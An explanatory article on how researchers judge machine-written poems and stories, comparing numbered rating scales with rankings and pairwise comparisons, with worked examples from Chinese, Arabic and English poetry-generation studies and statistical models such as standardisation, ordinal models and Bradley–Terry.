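# Rating scales and rankings in the human judgement of machine-written poetry and fiction

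## Why machine-written poems and stories are judged by people

Programs that write poems and stories belong to natural language generation, the branch of artificial intelligence that produces text in human languages. In *An evolutionary algorithm approach to poetry generation*, Manurung (2003) traces interest in computer verse back to at least 1962 and describes early programs that strung random words together or put them into gaps in ready-made sentences. An anthology by RACTER, one of the programs that filled gaps, was published in 1984. Today such programs are usually large language models, which have learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word and can write a sonnet or a short story in seconds.

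People who build programs that write poems and stories want to know whether the results are good, or at least better than earlier ones. They mostly find out by asking people to score each text on a numbered scale, or to compare texts and say which is better.

### No correct answer to check against

Anyone can check whether a program converts miles to kilometres correctly. Translation is harder to check, but the checker can at least compare it with a professional's version of the same sentence. A poem has no such reference, because a request for four lines about rain has any number of good answers, which need not share a single phrase.

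Readers also disagree about what is good, and tastes change over time. In *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, a tutorial for people who build creative software, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018) ask who decides that a work is valuable and find no stable answer. Van Gogh's contemporaries ignored paintings that later generations prized, and sexism long led people to overlook women's art. They advise naming the audience whose judgement is supposed to count.

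Automatic measures do not reliably show how good a poem or story is. Perplexity expresses how improbable a text's successive words are according to a language model. It is low for clichés and high for gibberish, and good lines can fall anywhere in between. Overlap measures such as BLEU count the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference text, but a good poem about rain may have no words in common with the reference poem about rain.

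In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested such measures on 100 stories by people, taken from the WritingPrompts collection, and 100 by five language models. Readers who did not know the source rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities. The researchers computed seven automatic measures on the same texts and correlated them with the ratings, on a scale where 1 means that both put the stories in the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of the correlations fell between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, one of the seven measures, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' ratings of creativity. The highest correlation, 0.29, was between a measure of repetitive sentence structure and how elaborate readers found the stories. Perplexity correlated most strongly with effectiveness, at −0.23,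 so readers tended to rate more predictable texts as slightly more effective.

Noise in the readers' ratings would lower all of these numbers, since no formula can match readers who disagree with each other. The result therefore doesn't prove that the measures are meaningless, but it leaves very little reason to use one instead of human readers.

Researchers still use automatic measures. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic measures in about 95 per cent, with BLEU and the related ROUGE still prominent. Studies of creative writing often report such measures alongside human judgements. For instance, *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) lists earlier generators, including a 2018 story generator whose builders reported both perplexity and a human evaluation.

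### Two ways of asking

Suppose a program has written three short poems about rain, and one judge reads them. Poem A rhymes neatly but is forgettable. Poem B has one startling image and a weak last line. Poem C is a jumble of nouns related to rain. On a rating scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), the judge gives A a 4, B a 4 and C a 1. The judge then ranks the same poems from best to worst: B, A, C.

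The scores show that C is far behind, but only the order shows that the judge prefers B to A. The order doesn't show how far behind C is, and it would be the same if all three poems were dreadful. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar point out in *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) that any method based on preference produces a winner even when everything is bad.

In pairwise comparison, a researcher shows judges three poems two at a time (A with B, A with C, B with C) rather than all at once, and asks which of each pair is better. This method is the natural choice when there are only two systems to compare. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three student judges compared the output of a specially trained model with that of an ordinary one, and preferred the trained model for creativity 70.3 per cent of the time.

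Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means that they have an order but the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3. Anyone who averages them is assuming that the steps are equal.

Strictly, a Likert scale is the sum of several agree-or-disagree items about one quality. To measure freshness, for example, a researcher might ask how far the judge agrees that the images are surprising, that the wording is unusual and that the poem avoids stock phrases, and then add up the answers. In this literature, "Likert" usually means any single rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Yang and colleagues use it for one-question ratings from 1 to 3 and from 1 to 5. A judge's odd reading of one question affects a single rating more than it affects a summed score.

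Expert judges have training or professional practice in the kind of writing they judge, while lay judges, whom researchers often recruit online, have neither. *Creativity in AI* (2024), a survey, describes evaluation by ordinary people as common and straightforward, and adds that some researchers doubt whether non-experts judge creative work well. The line between expert and lay judges varies from study to study. The two judges in *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026) had experience in Arabic poetry and literary arts. The students in *CreativeInstruct* had backgrounds in language technology and related fields, so their expertise was not in creative writing.

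The Arabic judges also worked blind. They read 400 poems, 100 from each of four models, in shuffled order and without the models' names. Hiding authorship matters even more when some of the texts are by people. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), 144 participants each read twelve haiku in random order, six by a machine and six by human poets. The human poems were the human baseline, against which the machine's were compared, and the researchers chose them so that weak or uncurated poems would not make the machine look better.

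How far ratings can be trusted depends partly on their reliability, which is how closely they match when other judges, or the same judge later, repeat them. Papers often don't report it. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) counts only 58 papers out of 173 that gave any figure for agreement between judges. The same reader's ratings can also change. When Sathya, Huang and Cheng asked 115 readers about machine-written stories in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), the ratings changed substantially between an immediate judgement and a more reflective one.

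Validity is how far a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. If judges asked to rate creativity all score the neatness of the rhymes instead, they will agree closely, but their scores will not measure creativity. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review of many experiments, notes that scales for creativity, originality and novelty overlap in meaning, though some studies treat them as separate, and that raters may interpret them differently.

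### Grammaticality, meaningfulness and poeticness

Many of the qualities on these forms go back to Manurung's 2003 doctoral thesis. Manurung defined them so that a claim that a program writes poetry could be shown to be false, not for use as a questionnaire.

The philosopher Margaret Boden suggested that readers of poetry, especially of a form as spare as haiku, supply much of the meaning themselves, so a computer's faults matter less in verse than in prose. Manurung disagreed, arguing that if readers can always supply a meaning, any random string of words counts as a poem, and the claim that a program has succeeded can never be proved false. He thought poetry should be harder to generate than prose, because it must also follow rules of form.

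Manurung proposed a deliberately narrow definition, under which a text is a poem if and only if it has three properties. *Grammaticality* means that the text follows the rules of a grammar and a vocabulary. These rules leave some room for poetic word order, as in Robert Frost's "I was in my life alone", but exclude a random jumble of the same words. *Meaningfulness* means that the text intentionally conveys some message under some interpretation. *Poeticness* means that the text shows poetic features, of which Manurung counted only those observable in the sound, such as rhythm and rhyme.

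A computer can check grammar, metre and meaning, at least roughly. Manurung's program, McGonagall, built sentences in a way that guaranteed they were grammatical. It scored metre by the number of changes needed to turn a draft's stress pattern into the target pattern, and meaning by the similarity between the draft's content and a target message. *Using Genetic Algorithms to Create Meaningful Poetic Text*, a later paper by Manurung, Ritchie and Thompson, describes poeticness more broadly as whatever distinguishes a poem from other text, but works with metre alone. The program could produce fairly meaningful text or exact metre if they relaxed the other requirement, but it had trouble doing both at once.

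A checkable definition of poetry leaves out most of what people read poems for. Manurung explicitly set aside metaphor, imagery and artistic merit. The resulting definition covers greeting-card verse but would exclude much free verse.

Later researchers asked human judges to score similar properties, as in the four criteria of Zhang and Lapata, but the meanings of the words changed. For *Shaer* (2026), a system for Arabic verse, three judges rated poems from 1 to 5 for coherence, meaning, fluency and poeticness. The researchers excluded metre from this human evaluation because it was meant to cover only semantic and literary quality. Poeticness therefore meant literary quality apart from metre, whereas in Manurung's experiments it meant metre itself, so two studies can both report a score for "poeticness" and measure almost nothing in common.

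### What researchers asked in 2020, and what they ask now

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar surveyed 23 papers from 2020 in which people judged the output of a creative text generator, to see how researchers run these evaluations. Twelve papers came from the main conference on computational creativity and eleven from the main conference on language generation. The generators' output included puns, rap lyrics, song lyrics, headlines, dialogue and six-word stories. Only two of the papers were about poems in the narrow sense, so the survey is better evidence about the field's general practice than about poetry.

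The most common method was a questionnaire with a numerical scale, which 14 of the 23 papers used. Nine of these used a five-point scale, and the rest used three, four or seven points, or a slider. The second most common method was asking judges for a preference, for example by having them rank whole systems, pick the best candidate, or decide which of two poems better fits a word like "original". Most judges were not experts. Three papers relied on experts, and a fourth, about an improvised theatre show, used critics' reviews as well as an audience.

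Most papers gave no reason for choosing the qualities that people judged. The two poetry papers both took their questions from a 2012 paper by Toivanen and colleagues: is the text typical of a poem, is it understandable, how good is the language, does it evoke images and emotions, and does the judge like it? Hämäläinen and Alnajjar found no justification for these questions in the 2012 paper either.

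They are scathing about the consequences, asking whether "fluent" means grammatical, sensible, or close to the judge's own way of speaking, and whether Americans would find American English more fluent than British English. If each judge settles such questions privately, an average of 3.5 is hard to interpret. Most papers didn't print their questions, and none reported testing the questionnaire first. The critics suggest asking about something concrete. For a pun on "missed steak" and "mistake", the question should name the pun, because a judge asked only "Is this humorous?" may laugh for reasons unrelated to the program.

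Only one of the 23 papers drew a real lesson from its human evaluation, and the reviewers had written that paper themselves with other colleagues. A program had turned ten generated Finnish poems into dialect. When judges rated the poems on five-point scales, the standard Finnish versions scored higher on every quality. When they saw both versions side by side, they more often associated the dialect version with originality, creativity and being like a poem. The two questionnaires mostly asked about different qualities, so the results don't cleanly compare scoring with side-by-side comparison. Still, a researcher who had used only one questionnaire would have seen only one of the versions favoured.

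In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers on text generation for evaluation terms. Among papers with human judges, the share that mention Likert ratings rose from 13.8 per cent in 2015 to 28.7 per cent in 2025, which made these ratings the most common method. Over the whole period the share was 19.0 per cent, against 13.2 per cent for ranking and pairwise comparison together. Because the search relied on keywords, some of the rise may reflect wider use of the word "Likert" rather than of the scales themselves. Still, the results show no sign that researchers are giving up scales for rankings.

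Model judges, language models that rate or rank texts in place of people, are new, and the two large counts disagree about how common they are relative to human judges. Yang and colleagues found model judges in 46 per cent of papers from 2025 and human judges in 43 per cent, down from 51 per cent in 2020. Schmidtová and colleagues found no decline in human evaluation over the past decade, and for 2025 they counted 224 papers with model judges and more than 650 with human ones. Some of the gap must come from method. Schmidtová's team used deliberately cautious keyword searches on a collection in which more than half the papers concern machine translation, while Yang's team had language models read each paper in full and kept only tasks with open-ended output. Poems and stories are a small part of either collection.

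## Rating poems on numbered scales

To rate a program's poems, a researcher picks the qualities that matter, such as fluency or emotional effect, and writes a question about each. The researcher then recruits a panel of judges, shows them the poems in random order without the authors' names, and asks them to score each poem on every quality. Finally, the researcher averages the scores for each program and tests whether the difference between two averages is bigger than chance would usually produce.

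Rating poems on numbered scales can take a lot of work. In *Compose Like Humans*, Shen, Guo and Chen (2020) compared seven programs for modern Chinese poetry with one another and with human poets. They drew 200 sets of keywords and had every program write a poem for each set. The judges were eight postgraduates with a background in literature. Each page showed them eight poems, one from each program and one by a person, in shuffled order and with no sources given. They scored each poem from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Each judge gave 6,400 scores to 1,600 poems, which took ten days on average.

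Removing names does not always hide the author, because a judge who knows poetry may recognise the poem. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Modal Chinese Poetry Generation Model*, used human quatrains that were not famous. Yi, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Chinese Poetry Generation with a Working Memory Model*, told their 16 experts to stay as objective as possible even if they recognised a human poem, but this instruction is a weak safeguard.

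For the last step most researchers use a t-test. It divides the difference between two averages by the amount that difference would typically vary by chance:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a program's average score, s is the standard deviation (how widely its scores scatter around the average) and n is the number of scores. By convention, researchers treat a t above about 2 or below about -2 as unlikely to be luck.

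### Four questions from 2014

The most widely copied questions come from Zhang and Lapata (2014), in *Chinese Poetry Generation with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They asked experts to score classical Chinese quatrains, poems of four lines with five or seven characters each, from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- *Fluency* asks whether the poem is "grammatical and syntactically well-formed".
- *Coherence* asks whether its themes and its logic have a structure.
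- *Meaningfulness* asks whether a reader gets "a meaningful message" from it.
- *Poeticness* asks whether the text displays "the features of a poem".

The questions were meant to test the three properties that Manurung and colleagues required of a poem, except that fluency replaced grammaticality and coherence was added.

Later researchers made only small changes to this set of criteria. *An Iterative Polishing Framework based on Quality Aware Masked Language Model* (2019) replaces coherence with consistency. *PoetryDiffusion* (2023) repeats the 2014 questions almost word for word and applies them to English sonnets as well as to SongCi, Chinese lyrics written to fixed tune patterns. Its five "experts" were university students of English and Chinese literature.

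*PoetryDiffusion* also averages the four qualities into one number. On sonnets its program scored 3.43 and ChatGPT 3.40, and the paper reports that its program surpassed every rival on overall average. If all five judges scored all 25 sonnets from each program, each average rests on 500 scores, and moving about twenty of them by one point would erase the lead. The separate scores are more informative. The program led on poeticness, 3.62 to 3.19, but trailed on meaningfulness, 3.32 to 3.60. Which one writes better sonnets depends on how much a reader cares about each quality, but the paper weights all four equally without giving a reason.

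### One word, several questions

The phrase "the features of a poem" is vague, so one judge may reasonably look for rhyme and another for imagery. Researchers who wanted more precision redefined poeticness in different ways.

*Chinese Poetry Generation with Planning based Neural Network* (2016) changed the question to "Does the poem follow the rhyme and tone requirements?" Classical Chinese verse sorts syllables into two classes by tone, and a quatrain must arrange them in a set pattern. Liu and colleagues reused the question's wording in 2018.

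The 2016 researchers also rebuilt Zhang and Lapata's program and had five experts score its poems, so the same design has scores under both definitions of poeticness. Its average poeticness score was 2.80 on five-character quatrains and 2.68 on seven-character ones in 2014, and 3.85 and 3.52 in 2016. Its fluency scores fell from 4.01 to 3.61 and from 3.44 to 3.02, so the new panel wasn't simply more generous. The comparison is imperfect because the poems, the judges and the wording of the fluency question also changed. But Zhang and Lapata designed their program to discard lines that break the tonal pattern or fail to rhyme, so it should score well when judges are asked about exactly those rules.

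Whether a poem follows the rules of its form is a clear question, but a computer can answer it. Liu and colleagues ran an automatic check of rhyme and tone, and a sample of human quatrains got a perfect score. Their ten experts gave a different set of human quatrains only 4.07 out of 5 for following the rules. Those poems may have had real faults, or the experts may have let other qualities affect this score.

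Yi and colleagues dropped the poeticness score, moved the rules of form and sound into fluency, and added a separate score for aesthetics. Their program, which has a component that controls tone and line length, scored 3.57 for fluency on quatrains, against 2.54 for the best rival. They acknowledge that including the rules in fluency contributed to this lead. A reader who took "fluency" in its 2014 sense would conclude that the program had much better grammar.

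Shen and colleagues defined poeticness as the overall quality of a poem, including whether it conveys a poetic image. The 2016 definition would have been of little use to them because modern Chinese poetry has few fixed rules. Their program scored 3.40 for poeticness and the human poets 4.42. Two years earlier, Liu's program had scored 3.87 and the human poets 4.07. The wider gap in the later paper does not show that programs had fallen further behind human poets, because Liu's panel judged rhyme and tone in classical quatrains, while Shen's judged the overall quality of modern poems.

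*Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* adds another definition. In a small trial of ChatGPT-5 as a judge of five haiku, it defines poeticness as imagery and emotional impact.

### Separate scores and a single verdict

Rating several qualities separately has a real advantage, which shows best in Lau, Cohn and colleagues (2018), in *Deep-speare*. Deep-speare is a program that writes quatrains in the manner of Shakespeare's sonnets. It combines a language model with one component for metre and another for rhyme. A professor of English literature scored 120 quatrains from 1 to 5 on four qualities without knowing their sources. Thirty were by human poets, thirty by the full program, and thirty by each of two simpler versions without the components for metre and rhyme. The averages were:

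| Source of the quatrains | Metre | Rhyme | Readability | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 4.00 | 1.57 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
| Model that also uses spelling and earlier lines | 4.07 | 1.53 | 3.10 | 2.93 |
| Full program | 4.10 | 4.43 | 2.70 | 2.90 |
| Human poets | 3.87 | 4.10 | 4.80 | 4.37 |

The program scored higher than the human poets on metre and rhyme but much lower on readability and emotion. Lau and colleagues attribute the first result to human poets regularly breaking the rules of form for effect. They conclude that researchers should pay less attention to form and more to the substance of good poetry.

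Lau and colleagues also published standard deviations, so anyone can run a t-test. For metre t is about 0.9 and for rhyme about 1.2, so the machine's lead on form could easily be due to chance. For readability t is about 14 and for emotion nearly 8, so this professor clearly rated the machine lower on both. They also suspected that the work on form had made the poems harder to read. Readability fell from 3.10 to 2.70, but this gives a t of about 1.8, which is only suggestive.

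The professor was also the paper's last author, which would be more worrying if the scores had favoured the program. The bigger limitation is that the scores reflect one person's taste, and another professor might be less bothered by obscure lines. Human poems had been rated differently the year before, in 2017, when Hopkins and Kiela found that they scored slightly higher than machine ones on form, readability and emotion, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry that reviews earlier experiments.

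In the Consensual Assessment Technique, experts in a field independently score the creativity of each work, without being given separate criteria or a definition of creativity. If they largely agree, the researcher takes their shared judgement as the measure. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) traces the method to a 1982 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile and reports that it is widely regarded as the gold standard for judging creative work. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) adapted it in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, using language models instead of experts to judge 90 poems.

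Without a definition, judges have nothing to misread, and nobody has to decide how much rhyme should count relative to feeling. This suits poetry, because a list of criteria will always leave out something that made a particular poem work. But a single score doesn't show what is good or bad about a poem. If the professor had given each Deep-speare quatrain one mark for creativity, the program would probably have finished behind the human poets, and its builders would not have learned that the metre was fine and the sense was the problem. The method also depends heavily on the choice of experts, since their agreement is the only evidence that the scores mean anything. The psychological depth researchers included non-experts because they wanted to measure how readers in general respond.

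### POEMetric, a current example

Li, Wang and Wilkinson's *POEMetric* (2026), a paper for the major machine-learning conference ICLR, aims to cover far more of what critics look for than the 2014 questions do. The researchers collected 1,309 English poems from two online archives and kept the 203 that followed a recognisable metre and rhyme pattern. Most were ballads (95) or sonnets (71), and the rest were villanelles, ghazals, sestinas, limericks and pantoums. Thirty language models then each wrote a poem matching the form and theme of each human poem, for a total of 6,090 machine poems.

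The models came from seven companies. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, two versions each of Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro, DeepSeek-v3 and DeepSeek-R1, and models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, some as small as half a billion parameters. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores apply to an older generation of models.

Judges read the instructions for a poem and then the poem itself, and rated their agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements included "The poem uses a varied vocabulary", "This is a good poem" and "The poem is written by a human". For three statements, judges could also explain their answers in their own words.

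Seven experts, including professional poets, professors and doctoral students, judged a sample of 58 poems, 13 of them written by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the thirty models, judged every poem. The paper gives expert averages for five models and highlights seven when it reports Gemini's scores. Where the table below has two numbers, they are the lowest and highest averages among those models.

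| Statement about | Experts: human poems | Experts: five models | Gemini: human poems | Gemini: seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the form | – | 3.00–4.10 | – | 2.29–4.26 |
| Following the theme | – | 3.90–4.40 | – | 4.91–4.99 |
| Varied vocabulary | 3.69 | 2.88–3.75 | 3.82 | 2.80–3.85 |
| Creativity | 4.23 | 2.75–3.50 | 4.02 | 2.15–3.31 |
| Idiosyncrasy | 4.08 | 2.50–2.90 | 3.95 | 1.24–2.17 |
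| Emotional resonance | 3.54 | 2.38–3.13 | 4.06 | 2.46–3.53 |
| Imagery | 3.85 | 2.38–3.00 | 4.49 | 2.99–4.30 |
| Literary devices | 3.69 | 2.88–3.63 | 4.67 | 3.08–4.38 |
| Being a good poem | 3.46 | 1.88–2.40 | 4.22 | 1.92–3.20 |
| Being by a human | 4.23 | 2.00–2.88 | 4.28 | 1.36–1.86 |

The results resemble Deep-speare's. The models followed instructions well and some matched the human poets on vocabulary, but they fell behind on nearly everything else, and furthest on idiosyncrasy, meaning personal character. The experts and Gemini both rated DeepSeek-R1 highest among the models for overall quality, at 2.40 and 3.20 respectively. Models built to reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better than o1 and o3-mini.

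Some of these scores are hard to interpret. The experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.10 for following the form, but only half of its poems passed an automatic check of metre and rhyme, even though the check tolerated considerable deviation. Either the check is too strict about variations that a poet would allow, or experts are forgiving about metre. Gemini's own judging was only partly blind, because it recognised 80 of the 203 human poems by their text or the poet's style, while the experts recognised one of the 13 they judged.

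The expert sample is also small. It has 45 machine poems, about nine for each of the five models, so gaps of a few tenths between models mean very little. The human poets' lead is much larger and appears in both sets of scores, so it is more believable. The averages are also consistent with only one expert having read each poem (3.46, for instance, is 45 points divided by 13 poems). If so, each poem's score depended on which expert read it.

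### Strict judges and lenient judges

Judges can use the same scale very differently. In a pilot test that Li and colleagues ran to choose their model judge, the experts' scores for overall quality averaged 2.43, Gemini's 3.00, GPT-4o's 3.69 and DeepSeek-R1's 4.26. A 4 was therefore far above the experts' average but slightly below DeepSeek-R1's. Human judges also differ from one another in this way, as some give a 3 to a decent poem while others consider it a very low score.

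Suppose two judges both think poem X is better than poem Y, but one marks strictly and the other leniently. If they read both poems, they give these scores:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem X | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Poem Y | 2 | 4 | 3 |

When both judges read both poems, X wins, as it should. Suppose that, to save time, the strict judge reads only X and the lenient judge reads only Y. X gets a 3 and Y gets a 4, so Y wins although neither judge prefers it. Adding more judges does not help if the strict ones are all assigned to X. Assigning the poems at random helps on average, but with only a handful of judges, one program can easily get more than its share of strict ones.

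The simplest way to stop strict judges from skewing the comparison is to have every judge read every poem, so that their strictness lowers all the averages equally. Shen's postgraduates spent ten days doing this. Li and colleagues had a practical reason not to ask for it, because poets and professors are hard to recruit and judging one poem properly takes time.

Judges may use different amounts of a five-point scale. Many people avoid the ends and give almost everything a 3 or a 4. Suppose two such judges prefer poem X to poem Y and score them 4 and 3, while a third, who uses the whole scale, prefers Y and scores X 1 and Y 5. X averages 3 and Y averages 3.67, so Y wins even though most of the judges preferred X. This may be fair if the third judge really feels that strongly, but not if that judge just tends to give extreme scores, and the scores don't show which is the case.

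A rating scale also cannot separate a clear poem from an exceptionally clear one if both receive the top score. In *Deep-speare*, the professor's average readability score for human quatrains was 4.80 out of 5, so most of them must have received a 5.

### Averaging numbers that are only an order

Lau and colleagues call their scale ordinal and then report averages and standard deviations. This is normal practice, though statisticians have argued about it for decades. A judge might see a small step from "poor" to "passable" and a large one from "passable" to "good", but averaging the scores treats the two steps as equal.

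If three judges each give poem X a 3 on a five-point scale, and give poem Y 2, 2 and 4, X ranks higher, with an average of 3 against 2.67. But the judges may not feel that the five points are evenly spaced. If the points are instead given the values 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, X still averages 3 but Y averages 3.33, so Y ranks higher even though the judges' opinions are the same.

Changing the spacing between points on the scale cannot reverse every ranking. If at least as many of one program's scores reach each point as its rival's, and more do at some point, the rival cannot come out ahead under any spacing. Large gaps such as Deep-speare's on readability are therefore unlikely to depend on the spacing, but leads of a few hundredths, like *PoetryDiffusion*'s over ChatGPT, easily could. Readers could check this if papers printed how many times each program received each score, but most of the papers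 here print only averages.

### What researchers can do about it

One remedy is to anchor the scale by writing down what each number means. The three judges for *Shaer*, the Arabic system, had a written rubric for each quality. The labels in *POEMetric* are weaker anchors, because a judge choosing "agree" must still decide how good a good poem has to be. Anchors work best for qualities that a judge can almost count. A 5 for rhyme, for example, might mean that every expected rhyme is there. A 4 for emotional resonance is much harder to describe without words such as "moving", which each judge will interpret in their own way. Anchors also do not make the steps between the numbers equal.

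Judges can also train together by scoring a few practice poems, comparing their marks and discussing the differences before the real scoring starts. This usually brings their scores closer, but they may simply be learning the researcher's taste, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence about the poems than it seems. Training together would also defeat the purpose of the Consensual Assessment Technique, which depends on experts reaching the same verdict independently.

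A third approach leaves the judges alone and adjusts their scores afterwards. To standardise, the researcher subtracts a judge's own average from each score and divides by that judge's standard deviation:

z = (score − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

Suppose the strict judge averages 2.5 over many poems, the lenient judge averages 4.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The strict judge's 3 for X becomes +1 and the lenient judge's 4 for Y becomes −1, so X is ahead again. The method also stops a judge who uses the whole scale from having more influence than one who doesn't. But it assumes that all the judges read equally good batches of poems. If the seemingly lenient judge had received better poems, standardising would remove a real difference. *POEMetric* also offered each judge at most ten poems, which is few for estimating a judge's scoring habits.

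Ordinal models deal with strictness and uneven steps together. They assume that a judge forms an impression somewhere on a continuous line, and that thresholds cut the line into the five scores. In a common version, the chance that a judge gives a poem a score of k or lower is

P(score ≤ k) = F(τₖ − q + s)

where q is the quality of the poem, s is the strictness of the judge, τₖ is the threshold between k and k + 1, and F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A computer finds the values that fit all the scores best. Because it estimates the thresholds from the data, nobody has to assume that they are evenly spaced.

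The model still requires overlap between the poems that judges read. If the strict judge reads only X, the lenient judge reads only Y, and no other poems or judges connect them, Y's 4 could equally reflect high quality or a lenient judge, and no formula can separate the two. The basic version also assumes that judges' thresholds differ only by a shift up or down, so it doesn't account for judges who avoid the ends of the scale. A researcher can give each judge separate thresholds, but estimating them takes far more scores than most poetry studies collect.

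Shen and colleagues thought their scores were more reliable because the judges saw eight poems on one page and could compare them. Comparing probably does keep a judge consistent from one poem to the next. But a middling poem may then earn a 4 among weak poems and a 3 among strong ones, so its score partly depends on the other poems on the page.

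## Ranking poems against each other and against human work

Shen's postgraduates could compare the poems while scoring them, but judges who rank poems only compare them. A strict judge and a lenient judge who both prefer poem X to poem Y will both put X first, so their difference in strictness doesn't affect the ranking. Nobody has to decide what a 4 means or assume that the steps between scores are equal.

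### Ways of comparing

A full ranking of n texts contains n(n−1)/2 pairwise choices, so ranking five texts once gives ten. But the judge has to keep all five in mind, which is manageable with quatrains and difficult with stories.

Forced choice suits longer texts because the judge reads only two and must pick one. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 pairwise judgements of human and machine writing from 544 readers.

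A forced choice between two poems is easy to explain but also easy to answer carelessly. In *Can Human Assistance Improve a Computational Poet?*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015) tested TwitSong, a program that assembles sonnets from rhyming lines found on Twitter. Each online judge compared four pairs of poems and explained each choice in a sentence or less. Two pairs were checks, in which one poem used lines picked by a published poet and the other used lines picked arbitrarily. The researchers kept only the judges who preferred the poet's version both times, which removed about half of the data.

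Someone who answers at random passes both checks a quarter of the time. If everyone else passed, losing half the data means two-thirds of the judges were guessing, and guessers still supplied a third of the remaining data. The checks also removed anyone who sincerely preferred the arbitrary version, so the remaining judges' taste was closer to the researchers'.

A forced choice doesn't show when a judge has no preference, and a panel can still split evenly. In *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing* (2019), ten people chose between two versions of each of ten poems, one written by a part of the program called the master and the other by a part called the apprentice. The master's version never won a majority, but some poems ended in a tie. An odd number of judges would have prevented ties, but it wouldn't have shown whether the judges cared which version won.

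Researchers can instead offer a third answer. *Chinese Poetry Generation with Planning based Neural Network* showed people a human poem and a machine poem with the same title and asked which was human, with "cannot distinguish" as an option. Non-experts either chose wrongly or could not tell in 49.9 per cent of cases. This does not show that they were guessing, because people who guessed between the two poems would be wrong about half the time without ever answering "cannot distinguish". If many of the answers were "cannot distinguish", the remaining answers were right much more often than wrong. Studies that offer a third answer should therefore report it separately.

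Best–worst choice needs less effort than a full ranking. For *ByGPT5* (2022), a study of a model that writes quatrains in a requested rhyme scheme and metre, judges looked at four poems at a time and picked the best and the worst for one quality. These two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the two middle poems uncompared. Each poem's score is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

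which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers made 120 sets of four from human quatrains and the output of four models. Four people judged rhyme and how human the poems seemed, while a single expert judged metre. Human poems scored highest on rhyme, with ByGPT5 close behind. On metre ByGPT5 came out above the humans, although that result depends on one judge, whose scores for every source varied widely.

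To check consistency, the researchers calculated scores separately from two halves of the answers and correlated them. The correlation was 0.77 for rhyme and 0.54 for how human the poems seemed. Best–worst choice therefore doesn't remove the vagueness from a question like the second, though it may let people answer precise questions faster.

Judges can also show how strongly they prefer one text. In *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, Belz and Kow (2010) had judges use sliders to compare short factual texts such as weather forecasts. The pointer started in the middle, and judges moved it towards the text they preferred, moving it further if their preference was stronger. For the forecasts, the computer recorded a number from −50 to +50, which the judges didn't see. Judges with no preference had to tick a box, so that the researchers would not mistake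 an untouched slider for an opinion.

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, used five levels of preference instead of a slider. They compared stories that models wrote from complete instructions with stories written from the same instructions given one at a time. One judge compared each of 30 pairs on how well the stories followed the instructions and, separately, on overall quality. Both methods have a problem that rating scales also have, since one person's slight preference may be as strong as another's extreme one.

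### Turning choices into scores

To average several rankings, a researcher can give each text a rank score:

rank score = (N − i) / (N − 1)

A text's rank score is its share of pairwise wins, meaning the share of the other texts that it ranks above. Among N texts, the one in place i, with 1 for the best, ranks above N − i of the N − 1 others, so its score is (N − i)/(N − 1). Five poems therefore score 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 from first to last. A Borda count leaves out the division and gives each poem N − i points, so first place among three is worth 2 points, second 1 and last 0.

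Shares of wins can mislead when poems face different rivals. A poem that wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with weak poems may be worse than one that wins half of its comparisons with strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, takes the rivals into account:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

P(i beats j) is the probability that a judge prefers text i to text j, and the positive numbers pᵢ and pⱼ are the strengths of the two texts. The ratio pᵢ/pⱼ is the odds that i wins (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019, *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*), so a text of strength 3 should beat a text of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Because only the ratio matters, strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same odds, and researchers usually fix one strength at 1.

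A computer finds the strengths that make the judges' actual choices most probable. With these strengths, each text's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If X beats Y at odds of 2 to 1, and Y beats Z at 2 to 1, then X should beat Z at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent of the time. This saves a lot of judging if preferences combine in this way.

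The strengths are estimates, so they need a margin of error. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer speech in Indian languages, researchers refitted the model to 500 random resamples of the judgements. They counted one system as better than another only if its whole 95 per cent interval lay above the other's.

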